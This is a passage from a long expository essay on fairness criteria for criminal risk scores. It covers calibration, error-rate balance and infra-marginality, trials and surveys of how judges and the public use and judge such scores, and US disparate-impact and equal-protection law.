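A high-risk label is about equally reliable in both groups. But among people who will not reoffend, Greens are seven times as likely as Blues to be labelled high-risk. If the label means staying in prison, Greens who would not have reoffended bear much more of the burden of keeping the public safe. The parole board also seems to treat wrongful imprisonment as less serious when the prisoner is Green.

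Hellman compares the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate across groups. She treats a difference in this ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The difference may mean that the data are biased or that the score adds to an earlier injustice. Her preferred remedy is better prediction, if necessary by letting the algorithm take race into account. This could help if, for example, unstable housing predicted reoffending for white people but not for Black people.

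If the ratio of false-positive to false-negative rates differs between groups, that is weak evidence that a court weighs the two kinds of mistake differently for different groups. In the earlier example of groups A and B, everyone faces the same threshold, so the court gives each kind of mistake the same weight in both groups. Yet the false-positive rate is 2.3 times the false-negative rate in A and about a sixth of it in B.

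### Infra-marginality

Suppose a court knows every defendant's exact risk and detains everyone above 50%. Groups C and D have 1,000 defendants each:

| Risk | Decision | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Detain | 0 | 400 |
| 60% | Detain | 300 | 300 |
| 40% | Release | 300 | 300 |
| 10% | Release | 400 | 0 |

The false-positive rate is 18% in C (120 of 660) and 47% in D (160 of 340). The false-negative rates are the reverse, 47% in C and 18% in D.

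A judge prejudiced against D might detain its members at a 40% risk while releasing members of C with the same risk. In this example, however, both groups have the same number of people near the threshold, and the court treats them identically. The gap in error rates comes entirely from the other 400 people in each group, whose risks are far from the threshold. This is infra-marginality, meaning that a group's error rates depend on its whole spread of risks, even when one threshold applies to everyone. The PPV is a weak test of prejudice for the same reason. It is 60% in C and 77% in D, although the court applies the same threshold to both.

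Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that error rates are a poor test of discrimination. They add that a group's false-positive rate can fall without its members being treated any better. Suppose prosecutors began charging 500 more members of group D with minor drug offences, each with a 4% risk of committing a serious crime. The court would release them all, and D's false-positive rate would fall from 47% to 20%, even though the new policy would only have made the group worse off.

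A court could also equalise false-positive rates by using less information. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of a violent rearrest in the Broward County data and set the detention threshold at 25%. They then gave increasing numbers of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score. When the false-positive rate for Black defendants had fallen to the rate for white defendants, the area under the curve (AUC) for Black defendants had dropped from 76% to 57%, barely better than chance, and those still detained were no longer the riskiest.

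The less wasteful way to equalise the rates was to raise the threshold to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, which contradicts its explanation.) Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can harm both groups, because the court detains white defendants whose risk does not justify detention and releases Black defendants who, if they reoffend, will often harm people in their own communities.

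One reply is that a single threshold serves the goals of whoever sets it. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. A lender can apply one profitable threshold to everyone and still widen the wealth gap between groups. Kasy would measure how decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such effects can justify different standards for different groups, but deny that equalising error rates is a good way to find those standards.

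Courts also do not know anyone's true risk. In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) measured how many people get a different decision from the one that a single threshold on their true risk would give. They found that enforcing equality between groups often increased this number. But they acknowledge that true risks are often unavailable, partly because a court sees how defendants behave only if it releases them. Infra-marginality, a difference between groups in the distribution of true risk, is therefore a possible explanation for unequal error rates, but an auditor still has to check for others. For example, part of the racial gap in PATTERN's false-positive rates arose because the score overstated Black men's risk relative to white men's.

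### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines a case where the true risks are known. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor uses the number on the coin as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can predict better.

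Suppose each kind of coin lands heads exactly as often as its label indicates:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Average score if heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score if tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

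Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness, including all those in the table. The predictor satisfies only calibration within groups and violates the other ten, yet it treats nobody worse because of their room. Half of the coins in each room land heads, so unequal base rates cannot explain the violations. Hedden concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

This is mainly an argument against the other criteria, and Hedden supports calibration more tentatively. He points out that if calibration failed, the same score would be stronger evidence about people in one room than in the other, which looks like treating them differently because of their room. He also thinks calibration is probably not enough for fairness. A violation of the other criteria can still be evidence of a problem, such as the use of a proxy for group membership.

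### Whether people are like coins

One objection is that a guess about a coin harms nobody. Hedden replies that even if we attached prizes and penalties to the predictions, nobody would be treated worse because of their room.

It may also matter that people do not get their criminal records at random. Hedden therefore replaces the coins with real people, including any features of theirs that result from injustice, and imagines assigning them to the two rooms at random. A calibrated predictor could again violate the other ten criteria. Society may have treated some of these people unfairly, but the predictor would not be unfair to anyone because of their room.

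A harder objection is that race differs from room assignment, because nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and a person's room does not affect their record. Hedden agrees, but says that one fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it. His example refutes the claim that error rates must be equal between any two groups, but not the narrower claim that they must be equal between groups with a history of oppression. Anyone who makes the narrower claim still has to explain why that history calls for equal error rates and not some other remedy.

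*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi, who argue that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One relevant difference is that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, while a defendant's score reflects what happened to other people with similar records. A defendant can object to being judged by what others did, but this objection applies to every actuarial score, including one with equal error rates, so it is not enough to justify requiring error-rate balance.

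Calibration also has a problem as a criterion, because everyone belongs to many groups and a score can be calibrated for some but not others. Suppose that among both Black and white defendants who score 40%, half are women with a true risk of 30% and half are men with a true risk of 50%. The score is calibrated by race but overstates the women's risk, much as COMPAS did. No imperfect score can be calibrated within every possible group, since the people who will reoffend are themselves a group. Someone therefore has to choose which groups matter, and the coin example doesn't show how to do that.

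Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines unlabelled coins that each have a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B. Scores can be calibrated within each room only if they take the room into account. If fairness cannot require both calibration and ignoring group membership, he would drop the requirement to ignore group membership. Insurers face the same conflict when the law forbids them to price by sex.

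### Long's argument against equal false-positive rates

Long asks what an individual could complain about, using the example of a teacher who marks 30 papers from each of two classes by the same standard. Each paper deserves either an A or a B. In both classes, 80% of the Bs she gives are correct.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
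| A papers wrongly given a B | 2 | 4 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in class 2, deserved an A and got a B. He can complain about the mistake, but Long argues that he has no further complaint about being in class 2, because the marking would have been the same in class 1. If the teacher had marked class 1 more harshly and given 12 Bs, three of them wrong, the false-positive rate there would still be only 15%, but Filbert would have reason to be glad he was in class 2.

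Long argues from this that, in general, a higher false-positive rate does not give people a reason to wish they belonged to the other group. Without such a reason, they have no complaint of unfair treatment as members of their group. Long concludes that unequal false-positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair.

The first premise depends on what we hold fixed. If Filbert's paper stays the same, changing classes makes no difference to his mark. But if he knew only that he would deserve an A, he would rather be in class 1, where the teacher gives 18 out of 20 such students the right mark. What we hold fixed matters more for race, because race can affect a person's record. A Black defendant who would have had fewer arrests if he were white has a reason to want the other group's treatment. But his complaint is about how the police produced his record, and equalising error rates might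 not correct it.

Long also argues that equal false-positive rates can require changes that nobody would consider fair. Suppose the government wanted to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. In Broward County, equal false-positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some white defendants would receive money while Black defendants with the same risk did not.

Long suggests that the appeal of equal error rates comes from a different kind of case. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are all known to be suitable for a caving trip, but 30 must stay behind. A fair lottery gives each person a 20% chance of being left out. (Long's text gives 25%, but 30 out of 150 is 20%.) A court cannot hold a lottery like this among people who will not reoffend, because it does not know who they are.

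False-positive rates can still matter indirectly. If a court needlessly detains many members of one community, the damage to families may build up, so that each further mistake does more harm. Long accepts that this extra harm could justify a higher threshold for that community, but the right threshold would not necessarily equalise the error rates.

### Whether fairness always requires calibration

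Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on how people use the score. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, and in the cases they consider, a practice wrongfully discriminates only if it makes one group worse off than another.

In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so they should watch whenever the chance of liking it is above 50%. The estimates are calibrated for women but not for men. If Bob sees a score of 60% when his real chance is 40%, he watches the film and can expect to lose 0.2. Over many films, men will usually do worse than women.

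Equal error rates would not solve this problem. Men and women might make the same number of bad choices, but the men might choose films they had a 10% chance of liking, while the women choose films they had a 40% chance of liking. The expected loss per bad choice would then be 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge decides whom to release on parole, using different thresholds for men and women to equalise the error rates. The high-risk label is then more reliable for one sex than for the other. They count only the harm of keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend face this harm equally often, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate, even though the labels are not calibrated.

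The second case shows less than it seems to, because the scores behind the labels can still be calibrated and the judge may need them to set the thresholds. The conclusion also depends on whom we average over. Groups with equal false-positive rates can still have different shares of *all* their members wrongly labelled high-risk, as the example of A and B showed. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging over everyone would require a different condition, though not calibration. They also leave out harm to crime victims and accept that other definitions of fairness could give a different answer.

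Other philosophers have questioned whether calibration is essential. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition, Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies. Spanning keeps some of calibration's useful properties but can hold together with equal error rates even when prediction is imperfect and base rates differ. Whether this resolves the moral conflict depends on whether Spanning keeps the properties that make calibration important for fairness.

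### When the base rates are unjust

None of these arguments explains why one group has a higher base rate. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror that reflects the past. If Black people were arrested more often than white people in past data, an accurate predictor of arrest will give Black people higher scores. A judge who relies on experience will also tend to see them as higher risk.

Her answer depends on why the groups' arrest rates differ. If arrest records misrepresent who commits serious crimes, and no better data exist, she thinks courts should stop using them to predict serious crime rather than adjust the scores to match a pattern nobody can verify. If the records are accurate but the groups offend at different rates because of past discrimination, the score correctly reflects an unjust situation.

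Equalising error rates in that situation may not help the disadvantaged group. Mayson points out that missing the same share of reoffenders in each group means missing more of them in the group with more reoffenders. In the example of A and B, equalising the error rates reduces the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk in A from 180 to 119, but raises the number of reoffenders labelled low-risk in A from 80 to 222. If the reoffenders' victims also belong to A, the group benefits only when a wrongful detention is more than 2.3 times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends.

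Some people draw the more radical conclusion that the state should not detain anyone because of a risk that society has unjustly created. Mayson describes this argument without endorsing it. It applies equally to a judge's own predictions and to scores, including a perfectly calibrated score with equal error rates. Solidarity in insurance rests on a similar idea, but releasing a dangerous person on parole can put others in physical danger, and they may be victims of the same injustice. Mayson wants courts and legislatures to debate openly whether to use risk at all, instead of weakening the predictions by requiring equal error rates.

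Her own proposal is that the state should, where possible, respond to a high score with support instead of detention. A false positive would then mean that someone received help they did not need. Over time, the support might also reduce the disadvantages that created the risk.

Support also changes the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a place in a housing programme costs a tenth as much as the harm done by one crime, and prevents half of the crimes that participants would otherwise commit. The place is then worth offering to anyone whose risk is at least 20%, which includes everyone in groups A and B. If it prevented only one crime in ten, it would be worth offering only to people who were certain to reoffend. The proposal therefore depends on how well the support works. It also leaves the question of fairness unresolved for any defendants the court still detains.

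Hedden makes a similar case for leaving the predictor alone and acting elsewhere. His analogy is a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A government could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes, rather than abolish it or add complicated exemptions. In criminal justice, it could pay reparations, reform the system or set different thresholds for different groups. But a company that sells risk scores can do none of these things, and a local agency can do only some of them. Hedden accepts that when nobody will make the other changes, there can be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair predictor.

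## Trials and surveys of how people use scores and judge their fairness

The error rates in the audits describe what would happen if judges detained everyone labeled high-risk and released everyone else. In practice, judges often don't follow the label. If they depart from it more often for one group, their decisions can have unequal error rates even when the score's error rates are equal.

### The Dane County trial

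Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The PSA uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex. It rates an arrested person's risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. In Dane County, a set of rules turns these scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person leave without paying. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), local officials choose the rules to suit their policies and resources, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations elsewhere.

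Kosuke Imai and colleagues describe the trial's design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the court saw the PSA. Nobody else knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not choose which half of the trial a case entered.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. These figures come from their counts:

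| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Court's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Court required cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Court required it when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Court required it when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

When the court saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), its decisions matched the PSA's recommendations slightly more often. About the same number of people had to post bail either way, but with the PSA they were somewhat more often the people for whom it recommended bail.

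It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a person who faced cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment still allows a comparison, because the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in each half of the cases. Suppose that share is 70%. If people who received signature bonds and stayed out of trouble make up 60% of cases in one half and 57% in the other, the court required bail needlessly in 10% of cases in the first half and 13% in the second. The 70% is a guess, but the difference is three points whatever the true share is.

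Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the PSA made no statistically significant difference to the number of mistakes, either overall or among white or non-white arrestees. They also estimated that more people in the county would have faced cash bail needlessly if the court had followed every recommendation, with a particularly clear increase among non-white arrestees. The county's rules may have contributed as much to this increase as the scores, since the county could have recommended cash bail only at higher scores.

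Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the court saw the PSA and 58% when it did not. Yet the share of all arrestees who committed a new crime was almost the same, at 28% and 27%, and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. People with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores, so the PSA added little information. Bail also seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people, so better bail decisions could achieve little.

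A trial like this gives strong evidence about one court, but it may understate the effect of a score. The same officials decided cases with and without the PSA, and they could have applied what they learned from the scores to cases without them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines how judges' habits can distort such estimates. It reassigns the Dane County cases to simulated judges and measures how much the estimated effect changes.

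### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky's recommendations were much more lenient than its judges' decisions, unlike Dane County's, which were harsher than its court's. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for defendants with a low or moderate risk level, who made up about 90% of cases. Judges had granted such release in only 32% of cases before the law. Under the law, judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

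*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. The rate of release without money bail started at 31% in the first group and rose by 15 percentage points more than it did among high-risk defendants. Judges had already consulted risk levels in an estimated 80% of cases before the law, so most of the change came from the recommendation rather than from new information about risk. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

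This design is weaker than a randomised trial because any other change in June 2011 that affected only lower-risk defendants would distort the result. For example, the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences.

An earlier version of Albright's paper gives results by race, for 119,427 white and 22,662 Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated lower-risk defendants of both races about equally. The recommendation then raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but 9.4 points for Black defendants, and a racial gap appeared even among defendants with identical scores. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get this kind of release. If judges had always followed the recommendation, there would still have been a gap of 3.3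 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

Most of the difference in response came from differences between judges. It shrank by three-quarters when Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, and the remainder could have been due to chance. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants. When that share was 10 points higher, a judge's response to the law was about four points smaller. Megan Stevenson, who studied the law first, had found a similar pattern in release from jail.

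These results change the interpretation of a 2019 finding, reported by The Intercept (2020), that Kentucky judges overrode moderate-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This gap can exist statewide even if each judge treats both races alike. In that case, a rule against treating defendants differently by race would leave most of the gap in place, but persuading the less responsive judges to follow the recommendation could narrow it.

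The effect also faded. According to The Intercept, Stevenson found that more than half of it had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they cover only the law's early years.

A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) compares Kentucky with Virginia, where judges receive risk scores for sentencing. In both states the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but incarceration rates hardly changed. Judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. In a later paper on Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Judges may consider young people less blameworthy, and a risk score does not measure blameworthiness. This leniency keeps more young people out of prison, both those who would reoffend and those who would not, whatever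 the score's own error rates.

### New York City's release recommendations

Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool predicts whether a person will return to court, because state law does not let judges set bail to protect public safety. The tool recommended release without conditions for 87% of Black people, 88% of Hispanic people and 85% of white people.

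When the tool recommended release, judges granted it in 83% of misdemeanour cases but only 30% of violent felony cases. In those violent felony cases, their decisions differed by race:

| Decision when the tool recommended release | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without conditions | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Bail | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Among people the tool recommended for release and judges released, about 90% attended every court date. If the same would have been true of the people given bail, judges set bail unnecessarily for about 40 of every 100 Black people in these cases and 26 of every 100 white people. The tool had recommended release for all of them, so this gap comes entirely from the judges' decisions.

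After Goh and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, housing and other factors, the racial gap in release fell from 17 points to 9, and the gap in bail fell from 15 points to 6. They conclude that judges give too much weight to past convictions and unstable housing, which the tool's score already includes. This is plausible, but the 90% figure describes only people whom judges released. Those who got bail may have been less likely to return, for reasons that the judge knew about but the score did not include. State law also requires judges to consider some facts that the tool leaves out, such as a history of using firearms.

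The city did not withhold the recommendation from judges in a random half of cases, so these figures cannot show how the tool changed decisions. Goh and colleagues do not know whether judges looked at the recommendations. For non-violent felonies, judges' decisions matched a recommendation to release 72% of the time in the Bronx but about 40% of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

### Laboratory studies

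A laboratory experiment can show people the same case with and without a risk score, which a court cannot do. In an early experiment in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict defendants' behaviour. Workers who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone. Using the score also led them to make higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave judges written cases and varied the defendant's wealth. The same risk information made prison more likely for poor defendants and less likely for affluent ones.

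Both experiments suggest that people can interpret the same score differently depending on whom it describes. They are weaker evidence of the size of this effect in court, because the participants knew their answers would not send anyone to jail.

### Which outcomes people call fair

Surveys measure people's opinions about what is fair, so they cannot show that a criterion is justified. Respondents' answers also depend heavily on what information the question includes.

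Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether people still want equal results when they learn that prediction is harder for one group. This was their way of presenting infra-marginality. They asked 85 people about an imaginary system that detects cancer in two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

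- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B

Participants rated equal accuracy as fairer when they saw no figures for the separate models or saw equal ones. When the separate models differed by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They preferred it clearly to 83% accuracy for both races, but the preference over 88% for both was statistically weak. The preference over 88% is surprising because that option would have helped Race B without harming Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models' results as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for both races.

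Participants' preferences also depended on how much training data they were told each race had. When the race with the more accurate model had three or 20 times as much data, participants did not clearly prefer any of the three systems. When it had less data, they more clearly favoured keeping the difference. In that case, they may have inferred that the difference reflected the difficulty of the task and not a failure to collect enough data.

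Tong and colleagues' survey does not establish their conclusion that people may reject widely used criteria such as equalized odds. Participants compared overall accuracy and never saw false-positive rates, calibration or base rates. They were not shown base rates because the researchers feared they would misread them. The wording was also ambiguous, since a system that "accurately identifies cancer" 88% of the time could be right about 88% of all patients or detect 88% of cancers. Most participants had some technical knowledge, and only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey finished it and passed the quality checks.

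An earlier survey, by Galen Harrison and colleagues in 2020, posed a choice closer to the one a court faces. In it, 502 online workers compared pairs of bail models, each of which equalised one property between races and let another differ. Participants tended to prefer equal false-positive rates to equal accuracy, but many strongly preferred the opposite. They also distinguished between "unbiased" and "fair". The two surveys are compatible, because a false positive in a bail case means that someone is jailed needlessly, whereas the cancer questions did not distinguish between kinds of error.

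People's views also depend on whether a question mentions favouring a group. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima et al., 2025) compared reactions to algorithms that ignore group membership, favour a disadvantaged group or favour a privileged one. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated algorithms that favour the disadvantaged about as highly as those that ignore groups, while conservatives and white participants rated them about as low as those that favour the privileged. In one set of comparisons, an algorithm that favoured the disadvantaged scored two points lower for fairness than one that ignored groups. It scored about a quarter of a point higher than one that favoured the privileged, but that difference could have been due to chance. People might therefore support equal false-positive rates when a survey describes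 only the rates, and oppose them when it describes the separate thresholds needed to achieve them.

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants weighed bias against privacy. For a system used in prison decisions, 48 of 99 people chose "no bias" even though it came with a high chance that an outsider could work out whose records had trained the system. Another 21 chose high bias with no such privacy risk, and the other 30 chose something in between. This shows that many people would give up some privacy for fairness, but it doesn't show which kind of fairness they had in mind.

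## United States law on group differences in scores

US courts have to apply the tests for discrimination that judges and legislators have adopted. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes the two main ones. Disparate treatment is intentional harm because of race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact is disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a seemingly neutral policy, whatever the intention. Changing a score to pass one test can make it fail the other.

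### How the legal tests compare with the statistical criteria

| Legal test | What a court examines | Closest statistical idea |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Whether someone's group influenced the decision | None. It limits the use of group membership, which calibration or error-rate balance may require |
| Disparate impact, step 1 | Whether a practice selects groups at different rates | Demographic parity |
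| Disparate impact, step 2 | Whether the practice is related to the job | Overall accuracy |
| Disparate impact, step 3 | Whether an equally effective practice would narrow the gap | A smaller gap at the same accuracy |
| Unfair discrimination in insurance | Whether price differences match differences in expected cost | Calibration |

The Constitution binds governments, including courts and parole boards, but prohibits only intentional discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment and allows claims for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. No general federal statute applies a disparate-impact test to criminal sentences, and the states regulate most insurance. Employment cases still matter for sentencing and insurance because they contain the courts' fullest discussion of predictions that are useful but affect groups unequally.

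### Equal protection and proof of intent

*Washington v. Davis* (1976) concerned a verbal test that Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a neutral rule does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. A challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose.

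The Supreme Court applied this requirement to sentencing in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Researchers had examined more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia. After adjusting for 39 other factors, they found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. The Court assumed the study was sound but upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence by five votes to four, because the figures did not prove that anyone in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

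A defendant who relied on an audit of COMPAS would face the same obstacle. A gap in false-positive rates does not show that a county chose the score because of its effect on Black defendants, and the difference in base rates could explain much of the gap without any intent to discriminate.

A government that openly uses race has a much weaker legal position. A court that set a higher detention threshold for Black defendants than for white ones would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and narrowly designed means. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, interprets recent Supreme Court decisions as allowing race-based remedies only for specific, identified past violations. A county that used race to equalise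 error rates because of society's general history of discrimination would probably fail strict scrutiny.

The standard for sex is somewhat lower, but accurate statistics are not always enough to meet it. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state showed that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The Supreme Court accepted that the difference was real but struck down the law because the figures did not justify restricting all young men.

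In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score that took the defendant's sex into account. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer in a car used in a shooting. The judge considered his COMPAS score and sentenced him to six years. Loomis appealed, arguing that the formula was secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The court reasoned that including sex makes the score more accurate because men and women reoffend at different rates. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

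This is a limited defence of calibration within groups. Loomis argued that the state had denied him due process, not equal protection, so the court did not decide whether a score that uses sex meets the standard in *Craig*. The court barred judges from letting a score determine a sentence. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges, among other things, that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

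### Griggs and the business-necessity defence

The civil-rights statutes of the 1960s did not define discrimination. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works* recounts that federal agencies interpreted them as covering discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court interpreted Title VII the same way in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

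Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer shows this, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

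Suppose an employer uses the scores of groups A and B to predict which applicants will fail in a job, and rejects everyone who scores 0.7. It hires 40% of A and 80% of B. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact, and A's rate is half of B's. The employer could reply that 70% of the people it rejects would have failed, compared with 20% of those it hires, which would probably satisfy the second step.

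Equalising the error rates would bring A's hiring rate up to 90% of B's, enough to meet the four-fifths rule. But the share of correct predictions would fall from 76% to 68%, so the employer could argue that the alternative is not equally effective. The employer would also be treating applicants with identical records differently because of their group.

The third step therefore applies mainly to the part of a gap that an employer can remove with little or no loss of accuracy. Jabri found that dropping the neighbourhood part of COMPAS scores barely changed their accuracy, so a similar change to a hiring score would be a much stronger candidate under this step. Emily Black and colleagues argued in 2024 that such alternatives are common, because many models can predict about equally well while treating groups differently. They also argued that companies should have a duty to look for these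 alternatives.

Hiring rates are also more practical to use as evidence than error rates. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so nobody can calculate directly how often it turned away good workers from each group.

### Manhart and Norris

An employer can also break the law by relying on an accurate prediction about a group. Women live longer than men on average, so the same monthly pension costs more to provide for women. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore required its female employees to contribute 14.84% more than men. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the mortality figures but held that the extra charge violated Title VII, because the statute protects individuals and many women do not live as long as the average man.

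*Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) extended this to benefits. Arizona offered its employees pensions from private insurers, all of which paid women less per month. Nathalie Norris would have received about $320 a month, compared with $354 for a man with the same contributions. The Court held that the state could not offer such a plan, even though every insurer on the open market used sex-based mortality tables.

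These rulings forbid employers to calibrate within groups when doing so requires using employees' sex. Suppose a pension costs $150,000 for the average man and $172,000 for the average woman. If equal numbers of men and women contribute $161,000 each, men pay $11,000 more than their pensions are expected to cost and women pay $11,000 less. The Court regarded such subsidies as a normal feature of group insurance, in which healthy people already help pay for the unhealthy.

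Neither case covers insurers that sell policies directly to the public. In *Manhart*, the Court noted that an employer could give men and women equal lump sums on retirement and let them buy whatever pension the market offered.

### The conflict between the two tests

From 1981 the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, compared each person's aptitude score only with those of others in the same racial group. Employers saw the same score for a Black applicant and a white applicant who were each at the 70th percentile of their group, even though their original scores differed. In 1989 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences supported adjusting scores by race. Like Cole in the 1970s, the committee objected that the test rejected capable minority applicants more often than capable white ones.

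In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to bar employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore cannot set the separate group thresholds they would usually need to equalise error rates in hiring.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 58% of white candidates had passed the New Haven fire department's exam for promotion to lieutenant, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results rather than adjusting the scores. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case,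 and it found that the city had no such basis.

An employer that finds a racial gap in its scores therefore risks a lawsuit whether it keeps the score or changes it. Rejected applicants may sue for disparate impact if it keeps the score, and people who lose out may sue for disparate treatment if it changes the score because of race.

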